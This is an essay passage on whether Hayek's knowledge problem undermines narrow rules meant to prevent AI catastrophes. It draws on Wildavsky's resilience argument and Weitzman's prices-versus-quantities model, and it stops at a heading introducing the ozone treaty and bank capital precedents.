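# Does Hayek's Knowledge Problem Apply to Preventing Specific AI Catastrophes?

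## Hayek's argument and the two replies

The knowledge problem, as the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) stated it, is that the knowledge needed to coordinate a society is scattered among its members, and no single authority can assemble it. Hayek developed this claim during the socialist calculation debate, a dispute over whether a centrally planned economy could allocate resources rationally without market prices. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) observed that objections to all sorts of regulation have relied on it for decades. By 2026, critics of AI regulation were using it against plans to make advanced AI safe.

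Whether Hayek's argument applies to AI depends on what governments are trying to do. Running an economy takes an enormous range of knowledge, but preventing one particular disaster, such as an AI model coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, may take much less. Also, only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models, so perhaps an authority could ask them for what it needs to know. These are two separate replies to Hayek, though they are easily confused.

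### Two critics

Adam Thierer (2026), in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, treats the safety debate of September 2026 as a repeat of the old dispute over socialist planning. Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, was responding to a month in which AI researchers resigned in alarm and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for a slower pace. His main target is "alignment", developers' work to make AI systems behave consistently with human goals and values. He writes that alignment is not "a computable math equation", and that people who treat it as one will drift towards the authoritarian schemes of earlier planners. He asks, "Aligned with whose values?", and argues that lawmakers cannot know what members of society value or which risks they would accept.

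That question is a strong objection to choosing one set of values and building it into every system, but a much weaker objection to the fear that a system will do something hardly anybody wants, including its developer. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that they do not want an engineered epidemic.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the more careful case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He wants courts to apply the general law of fraud, negligence and contract to new technology, adapting it case by case, while legislatures mostly hold back. He argues that a legislature would need two kinds of knowledge to write a welfare-maximising statute. To regulate self-driving cars, for example, it would need scientific information about sensors and decision-making software. It would also need to know how drivers in different towns treat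 traffic norms, how much risk each person will tolerate, how much convenience each would give up for safety, and what the local roads and weather are like. Dickinson thinks a legislature might get the scientific information, with difficulty, but that the rest is unattainable even in principle, because people often do not know their own preferences until they have to act on them. When he bought a house, he had to decide how much fire insurance to take out, and he says nobody, himself included, could have known the answer until he decided.

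Dickinson calls this a paradox, since governments have more data and better tools for reading it than ever before but still lack this kind of knowledge. Acemoglu is less sure and suggests that AI may have changed the nature of the problem. Dickinson then turns to existing laws and asks whether a ban on deceptive AI-made political adverts does more good than the harm it causes by scaring some people out of publishing parody. He answers that nobody knows, and that the law rests on the presumption that somebody does.

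His main examples are all of this type: deepfakes, manipulative web design, automated decisions, and data sharing. In each, the harm is moderate and spread out, and the benefit a rule would sacrifice is of similar size, so a small error about either could change which is larger. He also sets a demanding standard by asking whether lawmakers can find the best rule. Even if he is right about every example, whether the argument also applies to a rule meant only to prevent a catastrophe depends on what Hayek showed.

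### The argument of 1945

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, begins by asking what problem an economic system has to solve. If one mind had all the relevant information, including everyone's preferences and all the available means, the problem would be one of pure logic. Economists had already worked out the answer, which is that the rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in all their uses. Suppose a ton of copper can replace two tons of tin in one factory but only one ton in another. If a ton of copper moves from the second factory to the first, the first needs two fewer tons of tin and the second needs one more, so together they produce the same output with one less ton of tin. When no such move remains, the allocation is as good as it can be.

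Hayek objects that no single mind ever has those data. Separate people hold them as incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Knowledge of the ends is dispersed too, since only the individuals concerned know how much each of their purposes matters to them. The real economic problem is therefore how to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole.

Hayek then argues that everyone who decides what to do with resources is planning, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many people should plan separately. The better arrangement is whichever makes fuller use of what people already know, and this depends on the kind of knowledge involved. He concedes that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules. But he adds that relying on experts is "merely shifting the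 difficulty to the problem of selecting the experts", and that even solving that problem would settle only a small part of the wider one.

The larger part concerns local knowledge, which is what a person knows of the particular circumstances of a time and place. Hayek's examples include knowing of a machine that stands idle half the week, or of surplus stock that could cover a gap in supplies, and the shipper who makes his living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Hayek argues that such knowledge is worth as much to society as knowledge of better techniques, but that a central board can't obtain it, for two reasons. It changes constantly, and economic problems arise only because things change. It is also lost when it is converted into statistics, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in quality or location, and those differences may be what matters for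 a particular decision. So the decision has to rest with "the man on the spot".

The man on the spot, however, cannot see beyond his surroundings. Hayek's solution is the price system, which he explains with the example of tin. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails, the few people who know of the change directly shift their purchases, and the price rises. It does not matter which of the two happened, because other users of tin can save money by using less without knowing the cause. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to the makers of everything containing tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without anyone ordering them to. Even a single all-knowing planner, Hayek notes, would have to give every resource a number representing its importance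 in the whole scheme, and the price system provides those numbers without a planner.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a philosophical paper, divides Hayek's argument into an epistemic diagnosis and an institutional claim. The diagnosis is that socially relevant knowledge is dispersed, tied to situations and quick to change. The institutional claim is about how to respond, and Hayek's answer is to leave decisions to the people who have the knowledge and let prices coordinate them. The division is useful because the institutional claim does not follow from the diagnosis in every setting. Prices reflect scarcity very well, but nothing in the tin example suggests that a price would warn anyone of a rare disaster whose victims are strangers to both buyer and seller.

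Later writers often add tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. Most of Hayek's 1945 examples are not of this kind. The shipper, for instance, could report the empty hold if somebody asked him in time. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* cites a stock example from Michael Polanyi, the philosopher most associated with tacit knowledge, who held that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars now do what Polanyi's driver did, though the same essay cautions that driving is a narrow task in a constrained environment. The distinction matters for regulation because a duty to report can give an authority local knowledge, provided the report arrives before the facts change, but cannot give it tacit knowledge. For that, the authority would have to hire the people who have the skill or work beside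 them.

### What Hayek said about complexity and about poisons

Thierer relies less on Hayek's 1945 essay than on his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974). In it, Hayek attacked economists who believed that governments could secure full employment by keeping total spending at the right level. He said they had copied the methods of physics in a field where those methods fail. Physics succeeded with phenomena that depend on few variables, but markets are an example of what the scientist Warren Weaver called organised complexity, where the outcome depends on both the characteristics of many individual elements and how they connect. Averages therefore cannot replace facts about the individual elements, and no observer can collect all those facts.

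Hayek gives the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, an observer would need to know each player's attention, perceptions and the state of his heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, which nobody can know. But an observer who knows the rules of various games will soon see which one is being played and what kinds of action to expect. Hayek calls these "pattern predictions". They don't specify particular events, but experience can refute them, so they count as science.

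Hayek therefore warned that attempting the impossible does little harm in physics but can do more in social affairs, where the false belief that some power would do good tends to give an authority "a new power to coerce other men". Using that power, he argued, disrupts orderly processes that nobody designed. He concluded that a government should provide the conditions for growth, as a gardener does, rather than try to shape the result, as a craftsman does. The passage ends by saying that striving to control society may make a man the destroyer of a civilisation, and Thierer quotes this ending.

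The lecture leaves more room for preventive rules than that quotation suggests. A league can ban a dangerous tackle because it knows that tackles of that sort break legs, even if it can't forecast the score. That knowledge is a pattern prediction, which Hayek thought was possible. His argument rules out claims to know how the game will go.

Hayek's earlier book, *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), is more direct. It distinguishes controls on prices and quantities from restrictions on methods of production. Controls on prices and quantities keep competition from working, because prices no longer reflect changes in circumstances or guide anyone's decisions. Restrictions on methods can leave competition intact. Hayek writes that prohibiting "the use of certain poisonous substances", or requiring producers to take special precautions with them, is "fully compatible with the preservation of competition".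 He says the same of limits on working hours and of sanitary requirements, provided the restrictions apply equally to all potential producers and are not a hidden way of controlling prices and quantities. A few paragraphs later, he argues that direct regulation must replace the price mechanism where it fails because an owner's use of property harms others and nobody can charge him for the harm, as with factory smoke or some effects of deforestation.

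Scholars still debate whether the book attacks only full command socialism or also the interventions of a welfare state, as Makovi describes in *The Freedom of the Prices*. Makovi draws implications for modern command-and-control regulation from the book's idea of the rule of law, which he connects with the theory of prices in Hayek's 1945 essay. The book's passage on poisons is clear, however, and anyone who cites Hayek against every preventive rule has to account for it.

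Even within Hayek's exception, the regulator faces a smaller knowledge problem. Hayek says that once a restriction meets his conditions, the only question is whether its advantages exceed its social costs. Someone has to estimate those costs, which fall on people scattered across the economy, including people who would have found a use for the substance that no official has imagined.

### The scope reply

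The poisons passage contains an early form of the first reply, which depends on the idea of a narrow prevention goal. Such a goal is to stop one defined kind of failure rather than to direct a whole activity. Writers on AI policy mostly use only parts of this reply. A full reconstruction follows.

1. Hayek's argument shows that no authority can assemble the knowledge needed to allocate a society's resources, because that task depends on local knowledge and on ends that only individuals know.
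2. To stop one defined kind of failure, an authority needs to know what causes the failure and what would block it. It does not need to know the best use of every resource.
3. Knowledge of causes and of ways to block them is mostly scientific knowledge, which suitable experts can collect.
4. So Hayek's argument does not show that an authority lacks the knowledge to pursue a narrow prevention goal.

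The conclusion is modest. It removes one objection to preventive rules and leaves open whether any particular rule is wise.

Helen Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) comes closest to making the reply. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, borrows from the writer Virginia Postrel a contrast between "dynamism", a world of decentralised discovery and competition, and "stasis", a world of stability and control. She concedes that parts of the AI safety community have been too fond of top-down control, citing the 2023 push to license the training of frontier models. But she argues that catastrophic misuse of AI, or an AI system that escapes human control, could end the dynamic society that the critics want to protect, so someone has to deal with those cases first. She stops short of saying that these cases fall outside Hayek's argument. She also writes that a society that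 prevented the worst cases by massively concentrating power would not have succeeded.

Other writers supply parts of the second premise. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Kristian Stout (2026) asks where a risk attaches and whether a proposed rule targets that point or just gives officials broad, blunt power. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, calls for close study of the actual pathways to catastrophe and predicts that the necessary interventions will be less sweeping than either side supposes. It was written by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm who claim no special knowledge of AI. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, declares himself against "literally almost all AI regulation" in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, yet he has also co-written a proposal for statutes that would cover the largest developers. It seems quite possible to share Hayek's distrust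 of planners and still want some rules of this kind.

Premise 2 is the weakest part of the reply. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, argues that the law should target harmful outcomes rather than technologies, just as it punishes homicide but not knife-making. He remarks in passing that such an outcome can come about in a great many ways. That hardly matters for a law that punishes people afterwards, but it matters a great deal for a rule that must prevent the outcome, because someone has to find those ways and block them. Experts could list them if there were three, but if there are thousands, and new ones keep appearing wherever people use the technology, the authority needs the kind of local knowledge that, according to premise 3, it could do without.

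A narrow goal can also require very broad means. Toner's example is a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes that some future invention will destroy civilisation by default. The goal is only to prevent that one event, but Bostrom concludes that a general capacity to do so would require ubiquitous, real-time surveillance of the whole world, which is more than any economic planner ever asked for.

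Hayek also told regulators to count a rule's costs. Defenders of the scope reply can say that precision about those costs matters less when the harm is enormous. If a rule would avert a disaster that kills millions, it makes little difference whether the rule costs industry one billion dollars or five. This is a fair answer to Dickinson's point about parody and political adverts. It fails when nobody can estimate within reasonable limits how likely the disaster is or how much the rule would reduce the risk, because a terrible enough disaster would then justify any rule.

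Hayek was writing about resources, but the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later extended his argument to safety. Anyone making the scope reply therefore has to show, from the facts of each danger, that the argument doesn't apply to it.

### The concentration reply

The second reply leaves the size of the goal alone and looks at where the knowledge is. It too needs some reconstruction.

1. To prevent an AI catastrophe, an authority needs to know what the most capable models can do, how their developers train and guard them, and what has gone wrong with them so far.
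2. A small number of frontier developers hold that knowledge.
3. An authority can obtain it from them, by requiring reports, inspecting their work or hearing from their staff.
4. So the authority can assemble the knowledge it needs, and Hayek's argument, which depends on knowledge being scattered, does not stand in the way.

No single source sets out the whole chain, but several proposals make sense only if most of it is true. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses, which would let lawmakers deal with a few companies and ignore millions of users. Even a critic's newsletter gives the second premise some support. In *The UN Wants to Govern AI. It Can Barely Govern Itself*, kolaking uses the knowledge problem to argue against international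 regulation, but also reports a UN scientific panel's warning that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power and technical talent. This evidence is second-hand, and talent is not quite the same as knowledge of risk, but it is hard to reconcile with kolaking's picture of knowledge scattered across millions of minds.

Some existing law already addresses the third premise. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that this requirement exists because a model may be dangerous while regulators have no access to it and do not know they should investigate. The policy agenda *Radical Optionality* would add information-gathering powers and protections for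 employees who report risks, partly so that governments develop the expertise to understand the information they receive.

Dickinson disputes this premise in a part of his article separate from the one on self-driving cars. He agrees that firms know things the government does not. But he argues that an agency struggles to recruit machine learning specialists, and that even a well-staffed one will lack a feel for how companies use the technology. The most relevant information, he writes, is how users behave, how engineers tune algorithms in deployment and how firms weigh trade-offs, and this is "local, tacit, and not easily transferred from firm to state". If he is right, an authority cannot get this knowledge even if only a few companies hold it.

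He is probably only partly right. An engineer's sense that a training run is going badly may well be tacit. But when a company tests whether a model can help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the result is a document that the company can send to a government in an afternoon. The premise therefore has to be justified separately for each danger.

Even if the information arrives, the authority still has to judge it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that regulators who know far less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them. Dickinson expects large companies to present their internal practices as the proper standard, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. This is a severe case of Hayek's problem of selecting the experts, because the best-informed experts work for the regulated companies.

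The problem arises with alarming testimony as much as with reassuring testimony. When two Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI might wipe out humanity, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticised journalists for assuming that the people who build the technology must know best. Building a model gives a researcher knowledge of that model, but it may not give much insight into the odds of human extinction. An authority that relies on developers has to distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

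The reply also assumes that the developers have the knowledge. In Hayek's argument, somebody holds each scattered piece of knowledge, but a developer can read every number inside its model and still not know what the model will do in an untried situation. This makes the model look somewhat like the systems of organised complexity in Hayek's 1974 lecture. An authority that collected everything the developer knew would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

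### Independence, and three questions

Either reply can hold without the other. Suppose a government bans a poison used by thousands of small workshops. The concentration reply does not apply, because knowledge of how the workshops operate is scattered among them and the government could not gather it. The ban can still succeed because the government needs to know only that the substance kills, so the scope reply is enough.

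Now suppose that a government wants to steer the whole course of AI development towards the public good, and that three companies hold all the technical knowledge. The government could learn what those companies know about the risks of their models, so the concentration reply holds. But the scope reply does not apply, because the goal is as broad as any the planners of the 1940s had. The government would also need to know what hundreds of millions of people want from the technology, which the three companies cannot tell it, so Thierer's question about whose values to follow applies in full.

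Establishing or refuting one of these replies in defense of AI regulation therefore does not settle whether the other holds. Which reply holds in a given case depends on the answers to three questions.

1. **Can anyone define the failure in advance?** The scope reply needs a failure that experts can describe before it happens, well enough to say what would cause it and what would count as stopping it. "Harm from AI" does not qualify. A poison with a known effect does.
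2. **Who holds the knowledge needed to prevent it, and can that knowledge reach whoever decides?** The holders may be a few companies, a large number of users, specialists in another field, or nobody yet. Where somebody does hold it, it must still arrive in time, in a form that another person can use, and before someone able to judge it.
3. **Can an authority pursue the goal without directing much else?** A ban on one substance leaves the rest of a trade alone. Worldwide surveillance to stop one invention does not. The further a rule reaches into lawful activity, the more local knowledge the authority needs to estimate what the rule costs.

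## When a central rule can prevent harm without full knowledge

The scope reply assumes that experts can find out what causes a failure before it happens. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that they usually can't. He thought that people mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Because many people do this in many places at once, an authority that seeks only to prevent harm, not to run an economy, still has a knowledge problem.

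Wildavsky's version is in one respect harder to answer than Hayek's. Hayek's shipper already knows about the empty hold, but in Wildavsky's account the knowledge often does not exist yet, because nobody has run the trial that would produce it. An authority could question every company in an industry and still not get it. If Wildavsky is right, both the concentration reply and the scope reply are in doubt.

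### Learning from error

In his chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation, which he calls "a mode of control by a central mind", means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. In his medical examples, a government uses anticipation when it forbids the sale of certain drugs, and a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases gives a society resilience.

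Preventing expected harms can make it harder to respond to unexpected ones. Government demands for exhaustive tests keep some harmful drugs off the market, but they also slow the industry that people will need when a disease arrives that no official expected. Martin Katzman (1988), reviewing Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* for the Cato Journal, admired the book but found a weakness in this argument. Wildavsky played down medical technology as a cause of better health and paid little attention to improved drugs. Katzman pointed out that if new drugs do so little, delaying them is not a very serious objection to testing.

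Wildavsky (1979) had explained his preference for resilience nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated a few days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In it he defended his claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He wrote that the first models of a new technology are rarely reliable, and that they improve as people gain experience and remove the faults. If a rule stops the first generation, people can't learn from it to build the second. He called the opposing view "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm, and he thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

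Wildavsky also argued that too much prevention can make the remaining disasters worse. Possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so guarding against all of them is very expensive. Small organisations cannot afford this, and as they drop out, innovation slows and a few large organisations end up handling most of the risk. These tend to respond to trouble in the same way, and Wildavsky expected their response to be "as wrong as it is late". By then, prevention has also used up the resources society needs for recovery. He preferred to keep several sources of energy in use, so that one failure would not affect them all, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He was therefore willing to accept a central limit if it preserved variety.

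Wildavsky's point about resources rests on his belief that richer societies are safer. *Searching for Safety* compares the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake with the 1972 earthquake in Managua, Nicaragua, which was slightly weaker but killed far more people. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book and on Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, explains that wealth gives a society general resources it can use in almost any emergency, including one nobody predicted. Katzman accepted this as a broad historical pattern but doubted that it holds for small differences in wealth, noting that people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. This doubt matters for regulation because most safety rules cost a rich country a small part of its income, and Wildavsky's evidence does little to show whether losses of that size cause deaths.

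### When Wildavsky accepts prevention

Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better than anticipation, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He wrote that resilience is the inferior strategy only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated".

The first two conditions, knowing what the harm is and when it will happen, let an authority predict the danger. The next two are knowing how to prevent it and how much intervention that takes. The fifth is that someone acts on this knowledge, which an authority may lack the power or courage to do. Suppose doctors know that a certain drug injures unborn children if their mothers take it in early pregnancy. They know what the injury is, in which months it happens, and that keeping the drug from pregnant women prevents it, and a government can order pharmacists not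 to give it to them. A rule against the drug meets all five conditions. A rule meant to prevent the next unknown disease fails the first, because nobody knows what the disease will be.

*Implementation and Measurement of Strategies for the Unpredictable* (Longstaff, 2018) makes a similar point about resilience, describing it as most useful for risks that people cannot prevent or predict.

Wildavsky's conditions look much like the second and third premises of the scope reply, which also require knowing what causes a failure and what would block it. His are stricter because they also require knowing the timing and the dose. But he and a defender of the scope reply disagree mostly about how many dangers qualify, which people can settle only by looking at particular dangers.

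An authority may know how to block a harm while knowing little about what causes it. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) uses the example of Venice during the plague. The Venetians did not know that a bacterium caused the disease, but they knew that something was spreading it and that it was killing many people, so they quarantined incoming ships. Baum thinks the example suggests that such measures can be effective against a poorly understood threat, and he counts quarantine as a form of resilience as well as of risk reduction. However, the Venetians had already seen people die of plague, so their example supports the case for preventing familiar dangers much more than dangers nobody has met.

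In his review, Katzman suggested as a rule of thumb that anticipation is fruitful for a familiar technology whose consequences are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar technologies, he wrote, anticipation is difficult or impossible, and money may be better spent on a general capacity for emergency response. This advice is sensible for most products but doesn't help much with an unfamiliar technology that could cause a catastrophe, where anticipation may be impossible and emergency response useless. Katzman acknowledged that pessimists might say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microorganisms and chlorofluorocarbons. He replied that their fears could not be disproved, but that the abolition of plague and famine in advanced societies was beyond dispute.

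### Errors that nobody can learn from

Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered harms of this kind in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, an essay on the American presidency. They begin by observing that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, which works as long as people can cope with what happens. But if people had lost faith in their institutions, or if the world seemed so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, then, they write, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

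This concession is important because it gives a reason for prevention that does not depend on how well anyone can predict the danger. The problem Wildavsky and Weiner saw is that only a limited number of evils occur, out of a potentially limitless number that might. A government can err by omission, leaving an avoidable evil to overwhelm the country, or by exhaustion, using up its resources on evils that would never have happened. Wildavsky and Weiner put this as a question and did not say which error was worse.

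Wildavsky and Weiner also doubted that prevention would work politically. They described the preventive presidency as a deliberately exaggerated type, in which the president receives warnings far in advance and everyone plans calmly and in the open. They thought the planners' picture of how people interact did not fit a system made up of parties, congressional committees, interest groups and states. Even a government with excellent foresight might therefore fail Wildavsky's last condition, that somebody act as the knowledge indicates.

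In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky suggested that a society that relied on resilience would guard only against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and expect to deal with the rest as they came. Defenders of the scope reply want something close to this, with a short list of defined failures to prevent and freedom for nearly everything else. But somebody has to draw up the list, and they can include a danger that nobody has experienced only on the basis of a theory.

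Thierer argued over the same point in 2022 with another admirer of technological progress. *Draft for comment: Towards a philosophy of safety*, an essay for the website The Roots of Progress, had mentioned AI and genetic engineering as future technologies that might threaten humanity's existence. In the comments, Thierer urged the essay's author to read Wildavsky, whose book had inspired Thierer's own work on "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting people try new technologies without first asking an authority. He quoted Wildavsky's warning that making new things harder to try may itself be dangerous, because people then lose chances to reduce existing hazards. He added that his next book would extend this approach to AI.

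The author replied that he largely agreed. His one reservation was that with catastrophic risks an error would be too harmful to accept, and with existential risks people could not learn or recover from one. He concluded that the worse the risk, the more careful analysis and planning it requires in advance.

That reply exposes a real gap in Wildavsky's theory. He valued errors because people learn from them, and nobody learns from an error that kills everyone. The same gap affects Dickinson's preference for leaving new technology to the courts, since a court can award damages only if it and a defendant able to pay survive the disaster. But the reply does not supply the missing knowledge. Careful analysis of a danger that nobody has seen can still be wrong, and a long list of feared catastrophes would bring back the problem of exhaustion.

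Wildavsky had answered a version of the objection in 1979, when he asked why a prudent person should not just avoid the worst risks. He wrote that anyone who assesses a risk properly already weights the probability of each outcome by how awful it would be, so adding "let's be conservative" afterward counts the same fear twice. This is a good argument against treating every frightening possibility as decisive, but it is less convincing for human extinction, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. Extinction would also end all the later learning on which Wildavsky's case for resilience depends, and an assessment that left out that loss would understate the risk.

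A more promising defence of trial and error comes from Wildavsky, who saw it as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid or lessen large ones. This can work even for a danger whose final form would be irreversible, provided that lesser failures of the same kind come first and people notice and understand them. For example, an engineer who finds a crack in a test wing can correct the design before a plane crashes. Trial and error does not work if the fatal failure comes without warning, or if the early failures have different causes, so that people who fix them learn nothing about the fatal one.

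Baum wrote that people could do little to increase their capacity to withstand an AI far more powerful than humanity, so reducing the probability of its arrival might be more effective than building resilience. He also argued that people have some information about this threat and can roughly estimate its probability. For example, hostile AI seems more probable than hostile extraterrestrials because humans are actively working on AI. Such a rough estimate can justify putting a danger on the list, but it gives an authority almost no guidance on how strict a rule to write.

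### Setting a limit without knowing what it costs

How strict a rule should be depends partly on what it costs the people who must obey it, and Hayek said no central board could gather that kind of local knowledge. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out how a regulator who lacks this knowledge should choose between two ways of controlling something such as pollution. The regulator can fix the quantity, for example with an emission standard. Or it can fix a price, for example with a pollution tax, and let firms decide how much to pollute.

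Weitzman accepted Hayek's point about costs and cited the 1945 essay in support. He wrote that even the engineers closest to production could not say in advance how to produce a hypothetical quantity most cheaply, and that a central authority would know much less. The choice between setting prices and setting limits matters only when the regulator is ignorant of something. A regulator that knew everything could order the best quantity or announce the price that led firms to choose it, with the same result.

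In the model, a firm produces a good such as clean air. The marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, rises with output at slope C″. The marginal benefit, which is the benefit of one more unit, falls with output, so its slope, B″, is negative. If B″ is a large negative number, the damage grows very quickly when the air is dirtier than the regulator intended. The regulator knows both slopes but has only an estimate of the marginal cost. The true marginal cost differs from this estimate by a random amount, the cost shock, which has mean zero and variance σ². The regulator has to choose before the firm learns the shock.

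The regulator starts with the quantity of clean air at which it expects marginal benefit to equal marginal cost. If it fixes that quantity as a limit, the firm delivers it whatever the shock is. If it instead fixes the matching price, the firm produces clean air until the cost of one more unit reaches that price. The firm then produces less than planned if marginal cost is higher than the regulator expected, and more if it is lower. The difference from the planned quantity is the shock divided by C″.

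This flexibility has an advantage and a disadvantage. The firm produces less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap, and this saves an average of σ²/2C″ in costs. But the air is now cleaner than planned at some times and dirtier at others. Because marginal benefit falls as the air gets cleaner, people lose more from a bad period than they gain from an equally large good one. The average change in benefit is σ²B″/2C″², which is a loss because B″ is negative. Adding the two gives the advantage of a price over a limit:

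Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

If Δ is positive, the price does better. If it is negative, the limit does.

Suppose the shock is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so σ² = 1, and that C″ = 1. Under a price, the firm produces one unit less than planned when costs are high and one unit more when they are low, which saves 0.5 on average. If B″ = −4, damage rises steeply, and the swings in air quality reduce people's benefit by an average of 2. The advantage of the price is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the limit is better. If B″ = −0.25, the same swings reduce the benefit by only 0.125, so the advantage is 0.5 − 0.125 = +0.375 and the price is better.

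As Weitzman stressed, neither method gets the quantity exactly right once the shock is known. With a shock of +1 in the steep case, a regulator with perfect information would want the firm to cut back by 0.2 units. The limit allows no cut and the price produces a cut of one unit, so the limit comes closer. In the gentle case the ideal cut is 0.8 units, so the price comes closer.

The regulator's uncertainty about firms' costs, σ², affects how much better one method is than the other, but not which is better. If σ² doubles, the limit's advantage in the steep case doubles too, from 1.5 to 3. So where damage rises steeply, evidence that officials know even less about firms' costs than they claim strengthens the case for a fixed limit over a price.

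Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and branches of the military to supply the planes is inefficient, because some can spare them far more cheaply than others and the person giving the orders does not know which. Offering a price per flight would get the planes from whoever could spare them most cheaply, but nobody could be sure enough would come, and a shortage would be a disaster. It is better to order the planes and accept the waste. He makes the same argument about pollution near the level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, where a small change makes a large difference.

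A fixed limit can still make use of local knowledge. Weitzman notes that where many firms produce the same thing, it is even better in theory to fix the total by command and let a market divide it up. For pollution, the government decides how many permits exist, and firms that can cut pollution cheaply sell theirs to firms that cannot. The authority needs to know the safe total, but not which factory has an idle machine. Governments have set quantities in practice, as in the ozone treaty, which fixed limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

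The number of firms also affects the choice between a single price and separate quotas. If one firm's costs rise while another's fall, their errors partly cancel out, and a price moves production to whichever firm can do it more cheaply. Suppose that, in the steep example above, twenty firms with unrelated cost shocks replace the single firm, each shock still has a variance of 1, and the slope of their combined costs is still 1. The price's advantage then changes from −1.5 to +0.4. But if all twenty use similar technology and their costs rise and fall together, they behave like a single firm, and quotas again do better by 1.5. A few frontier developers buying similar chips and using similar methods would be closer to this second case, so their small number matters for a reason separate from the concentration reply.

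Later work has found that the original formula still applies in more complicated settings. In one extension, Weitzman let firms learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity still did better than a flexible scheme that let firms save or borrow permits. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) considers several governments whose pollution affects one another. Each government does best by applying the same formula to its own slopes of cost and benefit. But this calculation leaves out damage abroad, so a harm that rises steeply for the world as a whole may appear to each government to rise gently.

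This weakens one common use of Hayek, because a critic cannot defeat a hard limit merely by showing that the regulator does not know what compliance will cost. But Weitzman compared limits only with prices and set aside why an activity needs regulating at all, so his formula cannot be used to answer a critic who would leave safety to private trial and error. The formula also assumes that somebody can check whether firms comply. Weitzman thought that ease of checking could decide which kind of regulation to use in practice. For example, it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

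The model requires the regulator to know more about benefits than about costs. Weitzman wrote that firms know their own costs best but only the centre knows the benefits, because these depend on what all the firms do together and each firm controls only its own part. This is reasonable for the total amount of poison in a river, but much less so when the benefits depend on what millions of people want, which Hayek and Dickinson say no authority can know.

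The regulator does not need to know the benefits exactly. Errors about the height of the marginal benefit harm a price and a limit equally, so long as they are unrelated to errors about cost, so they drop out of the formula. Weitzman also thought that planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer a limit, as the safer way to avoid very bad mistakes. The worked example, with C″ = 1 and σ² = 1, shows why. A price can never beat a limit by more than 0.5, however gently damage rises, but the amount by which it can lose grows without bound as damage rises more steeply.

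The regulator still needs a rough idea of the level at which harm rises steeply. Suppose the fish in a river die once pollution passes 100 tonnes a year. If the regulator believes the figure is 150 and sets the limit there, the fish can die even if every firm obeys. People can find the true figure by studying rivers where fish have already died, but they have no such cases to study for a catastrophe that has never happened. Wildavsky described this position in his 1979 letter: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left."

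## Two precedents: the ozone treaty and bank capital rules

In 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans and one of the dangers on Katzman's list. Every country has since ratified the treaty. In 1988, bank regulators from the richest countries agreed on a common rule to keep banks from failing. Both rules were set centrally to prevent a specific harm. The treaty has almost eliminated the chemicals it covers, but the bank rule, after American regulators revised it in 2001, may have helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis.

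### What scientists knew in 1987

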